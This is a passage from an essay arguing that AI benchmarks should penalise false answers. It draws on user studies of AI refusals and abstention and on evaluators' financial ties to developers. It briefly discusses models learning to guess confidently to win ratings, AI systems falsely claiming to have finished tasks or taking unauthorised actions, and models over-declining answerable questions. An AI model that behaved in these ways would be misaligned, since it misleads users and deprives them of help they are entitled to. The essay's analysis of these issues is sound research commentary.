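Journals officially serve readers who want the truth, whereas AI developers sell to people who may prefer a confident answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 US adults 18 questions with responses. Some responses were true, some were false, and most participants also saw refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 when the system refused two questions, but made no clear difference when it refused four.

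Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues warn that models trained on ratings like these may learn to guess. However, participants had nothing at stake, and their overall ratings were about the same for systems that refused questions and systems that didn't. A developer whose system refuses some questions might therefore lose fewer customers than the ratings of individual answers suggest.

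Experiments on hedged answers have had mixed results. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI system. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance. Lower trust can also be an improvement because, according to UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and wording that conveys uncertainty helps them judge better.

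Even accurate warnings help only if the user can do better than the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores made people more selective about which AI recommendations they accepted. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Some users may be more willing to accept advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves experts accepted 53% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 38% among those whose AI had always advised. Participants who didn't consider themselves experts accepted 68%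 if the AI had withheld advice and 73% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result for experts is encouraging but comes from only 115 people. When the AI withheld advice from one group, it recommended a specific good option to the other, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. This unnecessary advice may have annoyed the experts, which would make abstention look better.

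Users are also unlikely to catch a model's guesses themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions about obscure visual details in films that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% when they could consult it.

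In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, the same rule as AA-Omniscience's net score. These stakes raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% among participants without AI, and from 2% to 8% among those with it. Participants who had both the AI and the stakes got only 16% of the questions right.

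Users' preferences give us less reason to expect the market to reward honest models. They also strengthen the case for penalizing false answers in tests, since a model's guess can also stop its user from admitting ignorance.

### Who sets the rules

When leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, researchers had few equally prestigious places to publish instead. AI benchmarks have no comparable group of editors. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) gathered 522 prominent benchmarks, including 166 for which at least two of five leading AI developers had reported results. Companies, academics and volunteers run such tests, and no single funder or editor can change them all.

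Evaluators handled Claude Fable 5, for example, in different ways. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the second model's answers in its scores, while Vals AI published scores with and without them. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Each choice was reasonable, but readers can't easily compare the scores.

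Some evaluators also have a financial interest in pleasing AI developers. Arena began in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena. Its paid evaluation service has since reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Its customers include AI developers, according to 杨 (2026), *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, so Arena sells services to companies whose models it ranks. Many journals also charge the authors whose papers they judge, but an AI developer can be a much larger customer than any one author.

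*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a small number of organisations produce most of the tests used for serious comparisons of leading models, and that most of these organisations have ties to the models' developers. If so, a few organisations could change evaluation a great deal, but they may be reluctant to offend those developers. Arena still added a ranking in October that covers unauthorised actions, misattributed facts and false claims to have finished a task. It needed no industry-wide agreement, although a separate ranking may have as little influence as a separate journal for null results.

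Benchmarks have no shared editor, so there is less reason to expect a common rule soon. Reform could still happen gradually, since registered reports also spread one journal at a time.

### Does the comparison mislead?

A sceptic could argue that evaluators don't need to learn from journals, because the problem with benchmarks is a faulty scoring rule that simple arithmetic can correct. Exam designers were penalizing guesses long before psychology journals offered registered reports. The comparison could even do harm if it led evaluators to treat "I don't know" as a finding and reward it as much as an answer. Models would then learn to decline questions they could have answered. Evaluators also can't use the higher share of null results in registered reports to predict how often a model will abstain, because researchers chose to submit those studies, while a model doesn't choose its tests.

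The sceptic is right about scoring models, but people decide whether a leaderboard adopts a penalty its customers dislike and whether a company publishes a score that makes its model look bad. We can't predict their choices with arithmetic, because they care about recognition, money and competition, as researchers and publishers do. Most null-results journals closed even though their founders also had a sound argument.
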